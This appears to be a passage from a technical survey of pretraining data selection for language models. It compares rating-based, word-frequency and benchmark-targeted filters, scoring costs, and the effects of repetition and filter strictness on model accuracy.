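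### Why ratings suit knowledge benchmarks

The QuRating prompt for educational value lists clear explanations, step-by-step reasoning, and questions and answers as examples of what to look for. The ten tests that Wettig and colleagues used include school science questions, reading comprehension and MMLU. The Ask-LLM prompt's criteria include usable knowledge of the world, and the DCLM classifier is trained on answers to questions. None of these methods uses a benchmark to score text, but the people who wrote the prompts and chose the examples described the kind of material that exam questions cover.

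The GPT-2 results support this explanation. The table gives the change in MMLU accuracy relative to random selection.

| Selection | Large, Muon | XL, Muon | Large, AdamW | XL, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, highest | −0.06 | +0.62 | +0.50 | +0.56 |
| DSIR | +0.04 | +0.85 | +0.03 | +0.61 |
| DCLM classifier | +0.90 | +1.67 | +0.92 | +0.67 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | +0.37 | +0.93 | +0.84 | +0.95 |
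| QuRating | **+3.07** | **+4.55** | **+3.68** | **+3.48** |

QuRating raised MMLU accuracy by at least 3 points in all four settings, including the one in which its overall average fell by 2.2. No other method did nearly as well on MMLU. Such a consistent gain is unlikely to be due to chance, even with one run per setting.

Text that a language model rated highly for polished and beautiful writing gave Wettig and colleagues their lowest held-out perplexity but little improvement on benchmarks. The quality being rated therefore has to be related to what the benchmarks test if selecting on it is to improve their results.

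Text chosen for knowledge can leave a model weaker in other areas. Wang and colleagues measured how well their models predicted held-out pages on ten broad topics, and QuRating did worst on every topic. For GPT-2 Large with Muon, the figure for entertainment was 4.27 with QuRating and 3.56 with random text. The figures for health were closer, at 3.40 and 3.21. The paper calls these numbers perplexities, but they are so low that they are probably losses per token.

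The order also changed on six other tests, which included exam-style reading comprehension and choosing the ending of a story. GPT-2 XL averaged 38.90 when trained on text selected by perplexity, 38.65 with DSIR, 38.63 with QuRating and 38.09 with random text. Perplexity, the worst of the three selection methods on the main ten tests, was the best on these six. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and they don't support a general ranking.

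### Selecting again from filtered text

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the part of FineWeb-Edu that its classifier had scored 4 or 5. Each method chose 30 billion tokens from this pool of 80 billion. Perplexity, DSIR, QuRating and the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers all came within about 0.4 points of random selection at both model sizes. Once one filter has removed most ordinary web pages, a second score adds less, as Xie and colleagues also suggested about The Pile.

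Random text from this pool averaged 41.28 with GPT-2 Large and 41.92 with GPT-2 XL, both trained with Muon. Random text from ordinary FineWeb averaged 39.72 and 40.29. The earlier educational filter therefore added about 1.6 points, more than any static score added in the main comparison.

This is hard to reconcile with the FineWeb-Edu classifier's result in that comparison. FineWeb-Edu was itself made by filtering FineWeb with this classifier, so using it to pick 1% of FineWeb should give a similar corpus and a similar gain. With Muon, the gain was only 0.1 points for GPT-2 Large and 0.5 for GPT-2 XL. On ARC Easy, GPT-2 Large scored 39.15 with text that the classifier picked from FineWeb, and 53.97 with random text from the high-scoring part of FineWeb-Edu. Even random text from the part scored 3 gave 48.39. The two procedures must differ in some way that can't be identified from the scores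 alone, and the main GPT-2 comparison may understate how much learned ratings can help.

### Ratings compared with measured influence

A different kind of test asks whether a highly rated text helps a model when the model trains on it. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* does this for program code. Its measure is

influence = loss on solved test problems before one training step − loss after it

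where the training step uses a single code sample. If the loss falls from 1.2000 to 1.1998, the influence is 0.0002. The experiments used a model with about a billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of code, and 20,000 new samples in ten programming languages. Continued training on the half with the highest influence generally gave better results than training on the other half, so the measure does carry some information.

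GPT-4o gave each sample an educational score from 1 to 5. Average influence tended to fall slightly as the score rose from 1 to 4, whereas with a useful score it would rise. It did rise on Java exercises. Most of the group averages lay between −0.0003 and −0.0002. Individual samples varied far more, with standard deviations of about 0.0004 to 0.002 for the main tasks. The score therefore barely predicts which samples help, and perplexity did no better.

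These results are a reason for caution about ratings for code, but they don't contradict the gains on web text. Nobody trained a model on the highly rated samples in these experiments, so their combined effect is unknown. Up to 90% of the samples received a score of 1 or 2, so the scores barely distinguish most of them. GPT-4o also graded samples one at a time, a procedure that Wettig and colleagues found less reliable with GPT-3.5. Sachdeva and colleagues had similar trouble with numerical grades and used the probability of "yes" instead.

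Influence is also an unstable standard, since it varies so much between training stages and tasks that no fixed score could agree with it on all of them. The rank correlation between the samples' influence at the model's 20-billion-token and 100-billion-token checkpoints was only 0.26. Correlations between tasks were sometimes negative, such as the −0.38 between one of the HumanEval sets of programming exercises and the data-science benchmark DS-1000.

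### Criticism of quality classifiers and ratings

A recent objection to all static filters rests on this instability. Wang and colleagues argue that a classifier gives each document a permanent value, while the document's actual value to a model changes as the model learns. The influence measurements for code support this premise but also suggest a limit to it. The correlation between checkpoints rose to 0.69 late in training, and samples with strongly negative influence mostly remained strongly negative, so a fixed score could still be useful for removing harmful text.

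Ratings may also not measure the quality of individual documents at all. Sachdeva and colleagues report similar benchmark results from different rating models, even though the scores from Gemma-7B and Flan-T5-Large had a rank correlation of −0.08. They suggest that performance depends on the selected corpus as a whole. Two raters could disagree about most pages and both still remove enough junk to help. Small rating models also selected advertising copy that larger ones rejected, so the choice of rater affects which documents remain even when it barely affects benchmark results.

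Human judgement may not solve this, because Li and colleagues found that people's ratings of quality were of limited use for identifying good training text. A classifier's agreement with human readers may therefore be a poor guide to how well it filters. Wikipedia-style rewriting has also been found to push pages past an educational filter. This is a more serious problem, because the rewriting changes the score without adding any knowledge for a model to learn.

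## Selecting text with the benchmark as the target

A selection method can use the benchmark's questions as its target set, or select text on which existing models' losses correlate with their benchmark scores. Either approach should raise accuracy on the chosen tasks almost by design, so results on other tasks are better evidence of general improvement.

### Word frequencies as a measure of fit

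Kim and colleagues measure how well a corpus fits a benchmark with unigram cross-entropy, which compares how often single words occur in each and ignores their order. If Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is the same share in the corpus, then

unigram cross-entropy = −[Q(w₁) log₂ P(w₁) + Q(w₂) log₂ P(w₂) + …]

This is the average loss, in bits, of a model that predicts the benchmark's words from the corpus's word frequencies alone. A lower value means a closer fit. Suppose half of a tiny benchmark's words are "plant", a quarter are "water" and a quarter are "gas".

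| Corpus | "plant" | "water" | "gas" | Unigram cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening pages | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25 bits |
| News pages | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 3.25 bits |

A corpus with exactly the benchmark's frequencies would still have a cross-entropy of 1.5 bits. The excess over that minimum, 0.75 or 1.75 bits here, is the KL divergence, which Xie and colleagues used to check DSIR. Because the minimum differs between benchmarks, we can use cross-entropy to compare corpora on the same benchmark, but not across benchmarks.

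Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch on C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu and tested them on ten zero-shot tasks. The table shows results on three of the tasks for the largest model, which had 3.36 billion parameters and was trained on 60 billion tokens. Each cell gives the cross-entropy in bits, then the accuracy.

| Task | C4 | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 11.65; 60.77% | 11.55; 70.20% | 11.19; 73.65% |
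| HellaSwag | 11.04; 49.02% | 11.06; 48.48% | 11.21; 46.63% |
| SWAG (what happens next in a scene) | 11.24; 50.91% | 11.10; 52.82% | 11.41; 49.37% |

Of the three corpora, the one with the lowest cross-entropy gave the best score on all ten tasks, and the one with the highest gave the worst. A general ranking of the corpora by quality could not predict these results, because the order changes between tasks. Nearly every benchmark word occurs in all three corpora, so the important difference is how often each word occurs.

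The ten tasks amount to fewer than ten independent tests, because the corpora fall into only three different orders across them. Some of the gaps are also tiny, and the MMLU scores are close to chance. Kim and colleagues also trained their smallest models on a fourth corpus, OpenWebText, which is an exception on SWAG. It fits SWAG slightly better than C4 does, but training on it gave an accuracy about one point lower.

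Unigram cross-entropy also fails where word order matters. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, DCLM had the lowest cross-entropy, but the 1.33-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 61.0%, while those trained on the other two corpora scored about 81%. The measure failed to order results on non-English tasks as well.

### A filter built on unigram cross-entropy

The comparison of whole corpora can't establish that word frequencies cause the differences, because the corpora differ in many other ways. Kim and colleagues therefore built a filter that changes the fit within one corpus. For each document, it calculates

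change = cross-entropy of the pool without the document − cross-entropy of the whole pool

The filter discards the documents with the lowest values, because removing them improves the fit most. Suppose a pool of 16 words contains "plant" four times, "water" four times, "gas" twice and six unrelated words. Its cross-entropy is 2.25 bits, as in the gardening example. Removing a document of four unrelated words lowers this to 1.83 bits, a change of −0.42. Removing the document "plant plant water gas" raises it to 2.69 bits, a change of +0.44. The filter would discard the first document and keep the second.

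The target was the pooled text of seven tasks: ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, SciQ, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SWAG. The filter kept the best-fitting 20% of documents, and DSIR used the same target. Kim and colleagues trained models on 70 billion tokens from each selection, with three seeds, and tested them on the seven targeted tasks and four others.

| Pool and model | Tasks | Random | DSIR | Filter |
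|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, 1.34 billion | Seven targeted | 58.85 | 59.85 | **62.49** |
| | Four untargeted | **46.57** | 43.79 | 46.22 |
| DCLM, 3.33 billion | Seven targeted | 62.95 | 63.01 | **66.26** |
| | Four untargeted | 48.75 | 46.23 | **49.56** |
| FineWeb-Edu, 1.34 billion | Seven targeted | 59.12 | 60.15 | **61.85** |
| | Four untargeted | 42.60 | 41.14 | **43.40** |
| FineWeb-Edu, 3.33 billion | Seven targeted | 62.80 | 62.77 | **64.64** |
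| | Four untargeted | 44.85 | 43.39 | **45.61** |

The filter raised targeted accuracy by 1.8 to 3.6 points over random selection, well above the variation between seeds of at most about 0.6 points. DSIR gained about a point with the smaller model and nothing with the larger one. With five solved examples in the prompt, the filter also had the highest average on both groups of tasks in all four settings, so its advantage isn't limited to zero-shot prompts.

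In a further test on DCLM, targeted accuracy rose each time the filter kept a smaller share of the pool, from 100% down to 20%. It rose about 14 points for each bit that cross-entropy fell. This is much better evidence that word frequencies affect accuracy than the comparison between corpora is.

Length normalisation removed most of DSIR's disadvantage on the targeted tasks, bringing it within a point of the filter in every setting and slightly ahead in one. DSIR tends to select short documents, while the filter appears to select long ones. The filter kept a fifth of DCLM's documents, which held about 227 billion tokens, compared with 155 billion in the same number of random documents. The kept documents were therefore nearly 50% longer on average. The experiments don't separate the effect of this extra length from that of better-matched words.

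Kim and colleagues also used the filter in the second stage of pretraining a 30-billion-parameter model. Training on 200 billion tokens, with only the web text filtered, raised MMLU accuracy from 71.17% to 74.28%. Training on about 2 trillion tokens of the usual mixture raised it to 75.61%. The comparison doesn't include a run on 200 billion tokens of the usual mixture, so it's unclear how much of the reduction in tokens is due to the filter.

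### Whether accuracy rose on other tasks

DSIR scored 1.5 to 2.8 points below random selection on the four untargeted tasks. Most of the loss came from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. DSIR's accuracy there was 3.8 to 9.6 points lower, perhaps because short documents give a model little practice with long passages.

The filter's average on these tasks stayed within a point of random selection, and Kim and colleagues conclude that its benefit is mainly limited to the target. However, two of the four tasks provide little evidence either way. All the models scored about 20% on CommonsenseQA, whose questions have five options, so their answers were probably no better than chance. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, varied by several points between seeds. Performance did improve on at least one untargeted task, LAMBADA, where the filter beat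 random selection in all four settings by 2.0 to 3.7 points, with standard deviations of at most 0.6. The filter was also slightly ahead on SocialIQA in every setting.

This may be because the target was less varied than its seven tasks suggest. HellaSwag and SWAG supply 84% of its words, and both describe everyday events. Text chosen to match them may also help with the stories in LAMBADA.

A second experiment reversed the roles. Kim and colleagues selected text for LAMBADA, BoolQ and SocialIQA and trained the larger model on it.

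| Pool | Target of the filter | Original seven tasks | Three other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | None (random) | 62.95 | 58.42 |
| | Original seven | 66.26 | 59.44 |
| | Three others | 61.27 | 59.62 |
| FineWeb-Edu | None (random) | 62.80 | 52.61 |
| | Original seven | 64.64 | 53.91 |
| | Three others | 61.13 | 54.46 |

Selecting text for the original seven tasks improved accuracy on those seven and on the other three. Selecting for the other three improved those three by about the same amount but lowered accuracy on the original seven by about 1.7 points.

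### Overlap with the test questions

The filter might also work by finding pages that contain the test questions. Kim and colleagues looked for 13-word sequences that occur in both a question and a corpus. On nine of twelve benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of questions had a match in samples of up to a million documents per corpus. BoolQ had the most matches, 11.25% in FineWeb-Edu, but these came from the passages that accompany its questions, not from the answers.

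They then removed the overlap in two ways. First, they left the matching questions out of the test, which changed the filter's advantage by at most 0.05 points. Second, they removed every DCLM document with a matching sequence, about 0.13% of the total, then selected text again and retrained the smaller model. With one seed, the advantage over random selection was 3.40 points, down from 4.13. Copied questions therefore can't explain most of the gain, although a search for exact sequences would miss paraphrases.

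The target included words from the test questions as well as the training questions. When Kim and colleagues measured the selected text against the training questions alone, its cross-entropy advantage over random text hardly changed (0.267 bits instead of 0.274 on DCLM). The two sets of questions have nearly the same word frequencies, so leaving out the test questions would probably barely change the selection.

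None of these checks removes the advantage of knowing the tasks in advance. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the gains as the most that a closer fit could add when the developer knows the tasks, and don't claim that the filter would help as much on tasks nobody had chosen beforehand.

### Matching documents to individual questions

Benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR) compares documents with individual questions and uses embeddings instead of word counts. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, describe the procedure:

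1. Compute embeddings for benchmark questions, taken only from the training sets, and for a sample of 10 million documents from the pool.
2. For each question, rank the sampled documents by similarity.
3. Score each document by the best rank that any question gives it.
4. Train a fastText classifier to recognise the top tenth of the sample, and use it to score the whole pool.

Because only the best rank counts, a document can score well by closely matching one question, even if it has nothing in common with the rest. The matches are loose even for top-ranked documents, which had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to their closest question, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction.

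Mizrahi and colleagues trained more than 500 models on text selected by BETR and other methods. When BETR selected text for the ten evaluation benchmarks, the DCLM filter needed 2.1 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. BETR did better on nine of the ten tasks. When the text was instead selected for 39 other benchmarks, the models still matched or beat the baselines on the original ten, which is good evidence that selecting for a broad set of tasks can help with others. Models trained on text selected for the ten evaluation benchmarks did best on those tasks but were less capable more broadly.

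Kim and colleagues found a larger loss on untargeted tasks when they gave BETR their seven tasks as the target. BETR beat random selection by 0.4 to 4.1 points on those seven but scored 3.1 to 5.2 points below it on the four untargeted tasks. LAMBADA again accounted for most of the loss, falling 10 to 19 points. Mizrahi and colleagues included LAMBADA in their ten tasks, so this weakness would not have shown up with their main target.

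BETR's results also show that word frequencies are only part of the explanation. On DCLM, its selection and DSIR's had the same cross-entropy against the target, 11.08 bits, but the smaller model scored 62.96% on the targeted tasks with BETR and 59.85% with DSIR. DSIR's preference for short documents may account for some of this difference, but BETR also scored slightly higher than the cross-entropy filter, whose selection matched the target's word frequencies much more closely.

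Like Axelrod's word-frequency method, Greedy Information Projection (*Aligning the Query Space*, 2026) accounts for the texts it has already chosen. It represents questions and candidate texts as vectors, picks a text, and subtracts the part of the questions' vectors that the chosen texts already cover, so the next text has to match what remains. If a target contains biology and law questions, a second copy of a good biology text adds almost nothing, while a law text adds a lot.

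### Using the losses of existing models

The second approach needs benchmark scores but no benchmark text. It looks for documents that models with higher benchmark scores predict better. An invented example with four models shows how this differs from ranking by one model's perplexity. The losses are in bits per character.

| Text | Model scoring 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | Pairs in which the better model has the lower loss |
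|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie notice | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 3 of 6 |
| Physics explanation | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 6 of 6 |
| Product codes | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2 of 6 |

The physics explanation would rank second of the three texts by any one model's perplexity, but it ranks first in the last column because that column depends on how the models' losses compare with each other, not on how high they are.

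In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) applied this idea to whole websites. They measured the losses of 90 public models on pages from 9,841 sites. For each site, they calculated a rank correlation between the models' losses and their errors on the target benchmark. They took all the text from the site with the highest correlation, then from the next, until they had enough tokens. They then trained a fastText classifier on the chosen sites and used it to select individual pages.

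To justify this, they assume that benchmark error rises with a weighted sum of a model's losses on the sites. Training on the sites in proportion to those weights minimises the same sum, so it should also minimise the error. The weak step is to treat a pattern among existing models as a guide to what training would do. Stronger models may predict a text better because of skills they learned elsewhere, in which case training on that text need not teach those skills.

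The first experiments used models with 160 million parameters, trained on 3.2 billion tokens. Selection by perplexity correlations beat DSIR on all eight benchmarks, although DSIR also had each benchmark's text as its target. Four of the eight were translations of LAMBADA. Among the seven methods, the average rank (1 is best) was 1.75 for perplexity correlations, 3.75 for no selection and 4.5 for DSIR. The DCLM classifier did slightly better, at 1.375, once the researchers added a language filter suited to each task.

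Thrush and colleagues then published a plan for larger experiments before running them, which committed them to reporting failures. With models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and a combined score from 22 benchmarks, their method beat the DCLM classifier on a lightly processed pool, and its advantage grew with model size. It gave no benefit on a pool that had already been extensively filtered. This was predictable from the correlations. They ranged from −0.07 to 0.32 across sites in the lightly processed pool but only from 0.23 to 0.33 in the filtered one, which left the method little basis for choosing between sites.

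Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, score individual documents instead of sites. Their method, PreSelect, uses the fraction in the last column of the invented example:

predictive strength = pairs in which the better model has the lower loss / all pairs

The method ranks six Llama models by their average score on 12 benchmarks and computes their losses on 900,000 documents. It then trains a fastText classifier on the documents with the highest and lowest predictive strength, about 200,000 of each, and uses it to score the full pool. Six models form 15 pairs, so predictive strength has only 16 possible values. The better Llama models are mostly the larger ones, so predictive strength probably resembles the comparison between a small and a large model in *ScalingFilter*.

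The table gives average scores on seven tasks for models with a billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens.

| Selection | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 28.1 |
| Perplexity correlations, whole sites | 28.6 |
| Lowest perplexity | 29.1 |
| Perplexity correlations, single pages | 29.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 31.1 |
| DCLM classifier | 31.2 |
| PreSelect | **33.4** |

PreSelect also beat a model trained on ten times as much random text, which averaged 31.3. Its lead over random selection was 3.1 points across a wider set of 15 benchmarks, down from 5.3. With 3-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens, PreSelect averaged 39.5, the DCLM classifier 37.8 and random selection 34.7.

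Billion-parameter models trained on text from C4 averaged 46.8 with PreSelect, 44.7 with random selection and 44.6 with DSIR. Shum and colleagues took the random-selection and DSIR figures from an earlier paper. ARC Easy and SciQ account for about three fifths of PreSelect's gain over random selection, so PreSelect may mainly help with school science.

The choice of models to compare is unsettled. When Shum and colleagues tried models from several families, the selected text was no better than randomly chosen text. They blame differences in how the models respond to prompts, which make the benchmark ranking unreliable. Thrush and colleagues succeeded with 90 varied models, but they averaged losses over many pages from each site, which probably reduces noise.

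### The dispute over benchmark-directed selection

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that every selection method has a target, whether or not its developers state it. Without a purpose in mind, nobody can say whether a mathematical proof is better training text than a poem or a news article. They cite the DCLM classifier, whose developers tried several sets of good examples and kept the one that gave the best benchmark results. In their words, "benchmarks do not merely measure progress, they implicitly guide it". On this view, naming the target is more honest than tuning towards it indirectly, and lets others examine the choice.

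A benchmark uses a small sample of questions to measure a much wider ability. The objection to choosing text to suit that sample is that it can raise the score more than the ability, which makes the benchmark a worse measure. Using only the benchmark's training questions avoids copying the test, but the problem remains because the training and test questions share topics, style and vocabulary.

The results of Kim and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. Under likelihood scoring, text with wording similar to the correct answers may raise their probability without teaching the model any new facts. Kim and colleagues think benchmark scores reflect both familiarity with the wording and the abilities the tests are meant to measure. Their experiments don't separate the two, and text that often uses a benchmark's words will usually cover its subject matter too.

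Inflation alone can't explain the gains on tasks outside the target, such as the cross-entropy filter's improvement on LAMBADA and BETR's results with 39 other benchmarks. But narrower targets led to losses on other tasks, which a developer who tested only the targeted tasks would miss. The 39 benchmarks may also share formats and subjects with the ten used for testing, so BETR's results don't guarantee success in open-ended use.

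A developer who wants a model to answer school science questions can reasonably choose text that helps it do so, and a higher score on such questions is evidence of success. But that score is poor evidence that the selection method is better in general than one that never used the benchmark. A fair comparison gives every method the same target, as Kim and colleagues did, and also tests the models on tasks that none of the methods targeted and on which the models do clearly better than guessing.

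*Aligning the Query Space* also allows users' own instructions to serve as the target instead of a benchmark. A developer with enough of these instructions could select text for the model's actual use and keep the benchmarks as an independent test.

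## What scoring costs and how much text to keep

Scoring is worthwhile only if it improves the final model more than spending the same compute on longer training would. When the reference model is small and the final model is large, scoring adds only a few percent to the training compute. A strict filter can also reduce the benefit of selection if it leaves so little text that the final model has to repeat it.

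### The cost of each score

When a neural network processes a token, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass therefore takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and perplexity and EL2N require only a forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass to compute the gradients. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about 6 per parameter per token.

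Suppose a developer keeps a share r of the pool and trains on each kept token once. The reference model then has to score 1/r tokens for every token of training. If it has R parameters and the final model has F, then

scoring cost / training cost = (2 × R / r) / (6 × F) = R / (3 × r × F)

At a selection rate of 50%, the reference model scores twice as many tokens as the final model trains on. For a 125-million-parameter reference model and a 3-billion-parameter final model, the ratio of scoring compute to training compute is 0.125 / (3 × 0.5 × 3), or 2.8%. The table gives the ratio for other model sizes at the same selection rate.

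| Reference model | Final model | Scoring cost relative to training |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 3 billion | 2.8% |
| Ten models with 125 million (EL2N) | 3 billion | 28% |
| 52 billion | 3 billion | 12 times |
| Ten models with 124 million (EL2N) | 124 million | 6.7 times |
| 52 billion | 124 million | 280 times |

The last two rows have the model sizes that Marion and colleagues used, but their experiments took less compute than the rows show. They scored a pool of 7.6 billion tokens once and trained each final model on 33 billion tokens, repeating the text. Scoring with the 52-billion-parameter model therefore took about 32 times as much compute as training one final model. By the same measure, scoring with the ten EL2N models took about 0.8 times as much, and training them took about 1.3 times as much if each stopped after 4.2 billion tokens. Ten models are probably unnecessary,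 since averaging did not improve EL2N's best result.

Scoring with a large reference model adds relatively less compute when the final model is also very large. Running a 52-billion-parameter model over the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text in DCLM's raw pool would take about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 5% of the 5 × 10²⁶ that *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* cites as an estimate for the largest training runs.

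The developer may also have to train the reference model. Ankner and colleagues trained theirs on 26 billion tokens, which adds 1.8% to the compute needed to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 60 billion tokens and brings the total overhead to 4.6%. Selection let these models match the baseline with 31% fewer steps on the Pile and 12% fewer on Dolma, so it saved compute overall. The net saving is smaller for their smaller models, which also trained on 26 billion tokens. If those had 1.3 billion parameters, as 20 tokens per parameter implies, the overhead is about 16% and the saving in steps is 22 to 24%. A team that trains several models on the same selection incurs the overhead only once.

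DSIR doesn't need a neural network. In a speed test by Xie and colleagues, it selected 100 million documents from the Pile in 4.5 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores. Computing the weights took 4.36 hours, estimating the word frequencies about a minute, and sampling six minutes. The work is easy to split between machines because each document's weight depends only on its own counts and the two frequency tables.

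### Longer training and repeated text

Ankner and colleagues expected selection to help more in longer training runs, because the selected text was better. To test this, they trained billion-parameter models on 130 billion tokens, five times their usual amount. The gain over unselected text fell from 1.89 to 1.74 points on the Pile and from 1.51 to 0.84 on Dolma. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.4 points, as in the earlier example, the fall on Dolma could be due to chance, but neither result is evidence that selection helps more in longer runs.

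A longer run may also have to repeat the selected text:

passes over the kept text = token budget / (selection rate × pool size)

Selecting 50% of a 1-trillion-token pool leaves 500 billion tokens, so a training budget of 500 billion tokens needs one pass and a budget of 5 trillion needs ten. Su, Kong and colleagues point out in *Nemotron-CC* that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM are less suitable for budgets such as Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens because they discard about 90% of their text. Nemotron-CC is a larger corpus made for such runs, but keeping only its best tenth would leave 630 billion tokens, according to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. A 15-trillion-token run would go through them about 24 times.

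Researchers often model the declining value of repeated text with a quantity called effective data, which *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes. If a corpus has U different tokens and the model makes n passes over it, a common formula is

effective data = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−(n − 1)/R\*))]

The constant R\* comes from fitting the formula to training runs. Suppose it is 15.

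| Passes | Worth this many passes of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16.0 |

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as training once on four times as much new text, but ten passes over 100 billion tokens are only about as good as one pass over 780 billion new tokens. A filter strict enough to require ten passes is therefore worthwhile if the quality of the text it keeps makes up for the 220 billion tokens lost relative to a trillion new ones.

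Selected text doesn't seem to tolerate more repetition than ordinary text. Ankner and colleagues' gains from selection lasted for up to four passes over the selected half, which is as much training as two passes over the whole pool. Models trained without selection also kept their accuracy for up to four passes. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, where C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM lost value at a similar rate when repeated, as measured by perplexity on held-out C4 text.

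Changing the training recipe can reduce the harm from repetition. Fang and colleagues raised the weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so makes the model less likely to memorise its training text. The table shows normalised accuracy over 22 tasks for models with 12.6 billion parameters, all trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM text.

| Passes | Usual weight decay | Twice as much | Three times as much |
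|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **55.0** | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | **54.6** | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | **53.9** | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | **52.3** | 51.3 |

Doubling the weight decay recovers more than half of the loss from ten passes. Fang and colleagues suggest raising it in proportion to the square root of the number of passes. That would be a factor of 3.2 for ten passes, although doubling worked better than tripling in this test.

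With well-chosen weight decay, ten passes over DCLM's text gave better results than one pass over RefinedWeb, the pool ten times larger from which DCLM's classifier had selected that text. This held at several compute budgets, so a developer shouldn't reject a strict filter merely because the remaining text would have to be repeated. However, Fang and colleagues expect the looser corpus to give better results when text is much scarcer than compute, because it would need only a few passes while the stricter one would need dozens.

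*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) gives an example of a filter that is too strict. After 30 billion training tokens, a model trained with the top 1% of a quality ranking had a loss of 2.80, while a model trained with the next 9%, which ranked lower but contained much more text, had a loss of 2.33.

### Larger models and looser filters

Larger training runs favour looser filters even without repetition. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* tests this by ranking Nemotron-CC with BETR, the method that matches documents to benchmark questions, and keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of tokens. Each model has the best size for its compute budget, and the analysis assumes that new text never runs out. The best rate roughly follows

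percentage kept = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is the number of training operations. This gives about 4% at 10²⁰ operations, 13% at 10²² and 22% at 10²³. Among the four rates in the experiment, 3% was best at the smallest of these budgets and 30% is the predicted best at the largest. The fitted models used between 10¹⁹ and 10²² operations, so the prediction for 10²³ is an extrapolation.

This is probably because a larger model can learn from messier text without losing as much of what it learns from clean text. When only the training run grew longer, the best rate rose much more slowly. A developer who trains a small model for a long time should therefore filter more strictly than the formula suggests, if there is enough text.

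With enough compute, filtering may not help. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, raw text eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions for models with at least 330 million parameters. A model with 15 million parameters still did better on filtered text after 100 billion tokens of training.

Even damaged text can help a large enough model. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto added extra web documents with their words in random order, which lowered the loss of a 330-million-parameter model but hurt a 15-million-parameter one. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" leaves "France" and "Paris" close together, so the larger model can still learn that they are related.

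The larger the pool, the more training a model needs before raw text beats filtered text. A billion-parameter model trained on raw text did better than one trained on RefinedWeb's filtered version only after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. If this trend continued to DCLM's raw pool of 240 trillion tokens, raw text would overtake filtered text at around 10³⁰ training operations, about 2,000 times the estimate for the largest current runs. This projection is very uncertain because DCLM's pool is 24,000 times larger than any in the experiments.

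The BETR formula predicts that keeping all the text becomes optimal at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the 10³⁰ projected for an unfiltered crawl, although the simple power law may fail as the share kept nears 100%. The gap is partly due to BETR's use of Nemotron-CC, which has already had much of the worst web text removed. BETR's results also concern benchmark accuracy, while the experiments on raw text mainly measure held-out loss.

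These results are compatible with those of Fang and colleagues, who gave each model a fixed token budget and didn't have to repeat the more loosely filtered corpus. In the experiments on raw text, each model trained for as long as it kept improving, which exhausts a small, clean corpus first. Most developers' situation is closer to the fixed budget, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* also predicts that filtering will remain important for them.

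### Choosing text during training

Some methods update their scores as the model learns, but many of them cost too much. Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, propose a cheaper one:

1. Compute an embedding for every document before training.
2. At each training step, load several times as many tokens as the step needs. Score each document by a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding, and train on those with the highest scores.
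3. During the normal backward pass, measure how closely each document's gradient agrees with the gradient on some target text. This estimates how much the document lowers the loss on the target.
4. Use these measurements to update the weights in the sum.

Only the documents chosen for training go through the language model. In the main experiment, the target came from the training questions of five benchmarks. The table gives results for a 124-million-parameter model trained on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb. "Similarity" is a fixed score comparing a document's embedding with the average embedding of the target. MATES periodically trains a small BERT model to predict how much a document will help.

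| Selection | Share of candidates kept | GPU-hours | Loss on target benchmarks | Accuracy on eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | | 28.8 | 3.521 | 43.22 |
| DSIR | 25% | 34.7 | 3.452 | 43.09 |
| Similarity | 25% | 32.8 | 3.321 | 45.11 |
| DAiSy | 25% | 33.7 | 3.299 | 45.15 |
| MATES | 20% | 76.8 | 3.435 | 43.61 |
| Similarity | 1.6% | 43.5 | 3.129 | 46.38 |
| DAiSy | 1.6% | 43.4 | 3.040 | **48.52** |

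Updating the score during training adds almost nothing to a good fixed score when a quarter of the candidates are kept, but it gives an advantage of about 2 points when only one in 64 is kept. Each result comes from a single run, though the advantage at one in 64 was similar for a second model, with 720 million parameters.

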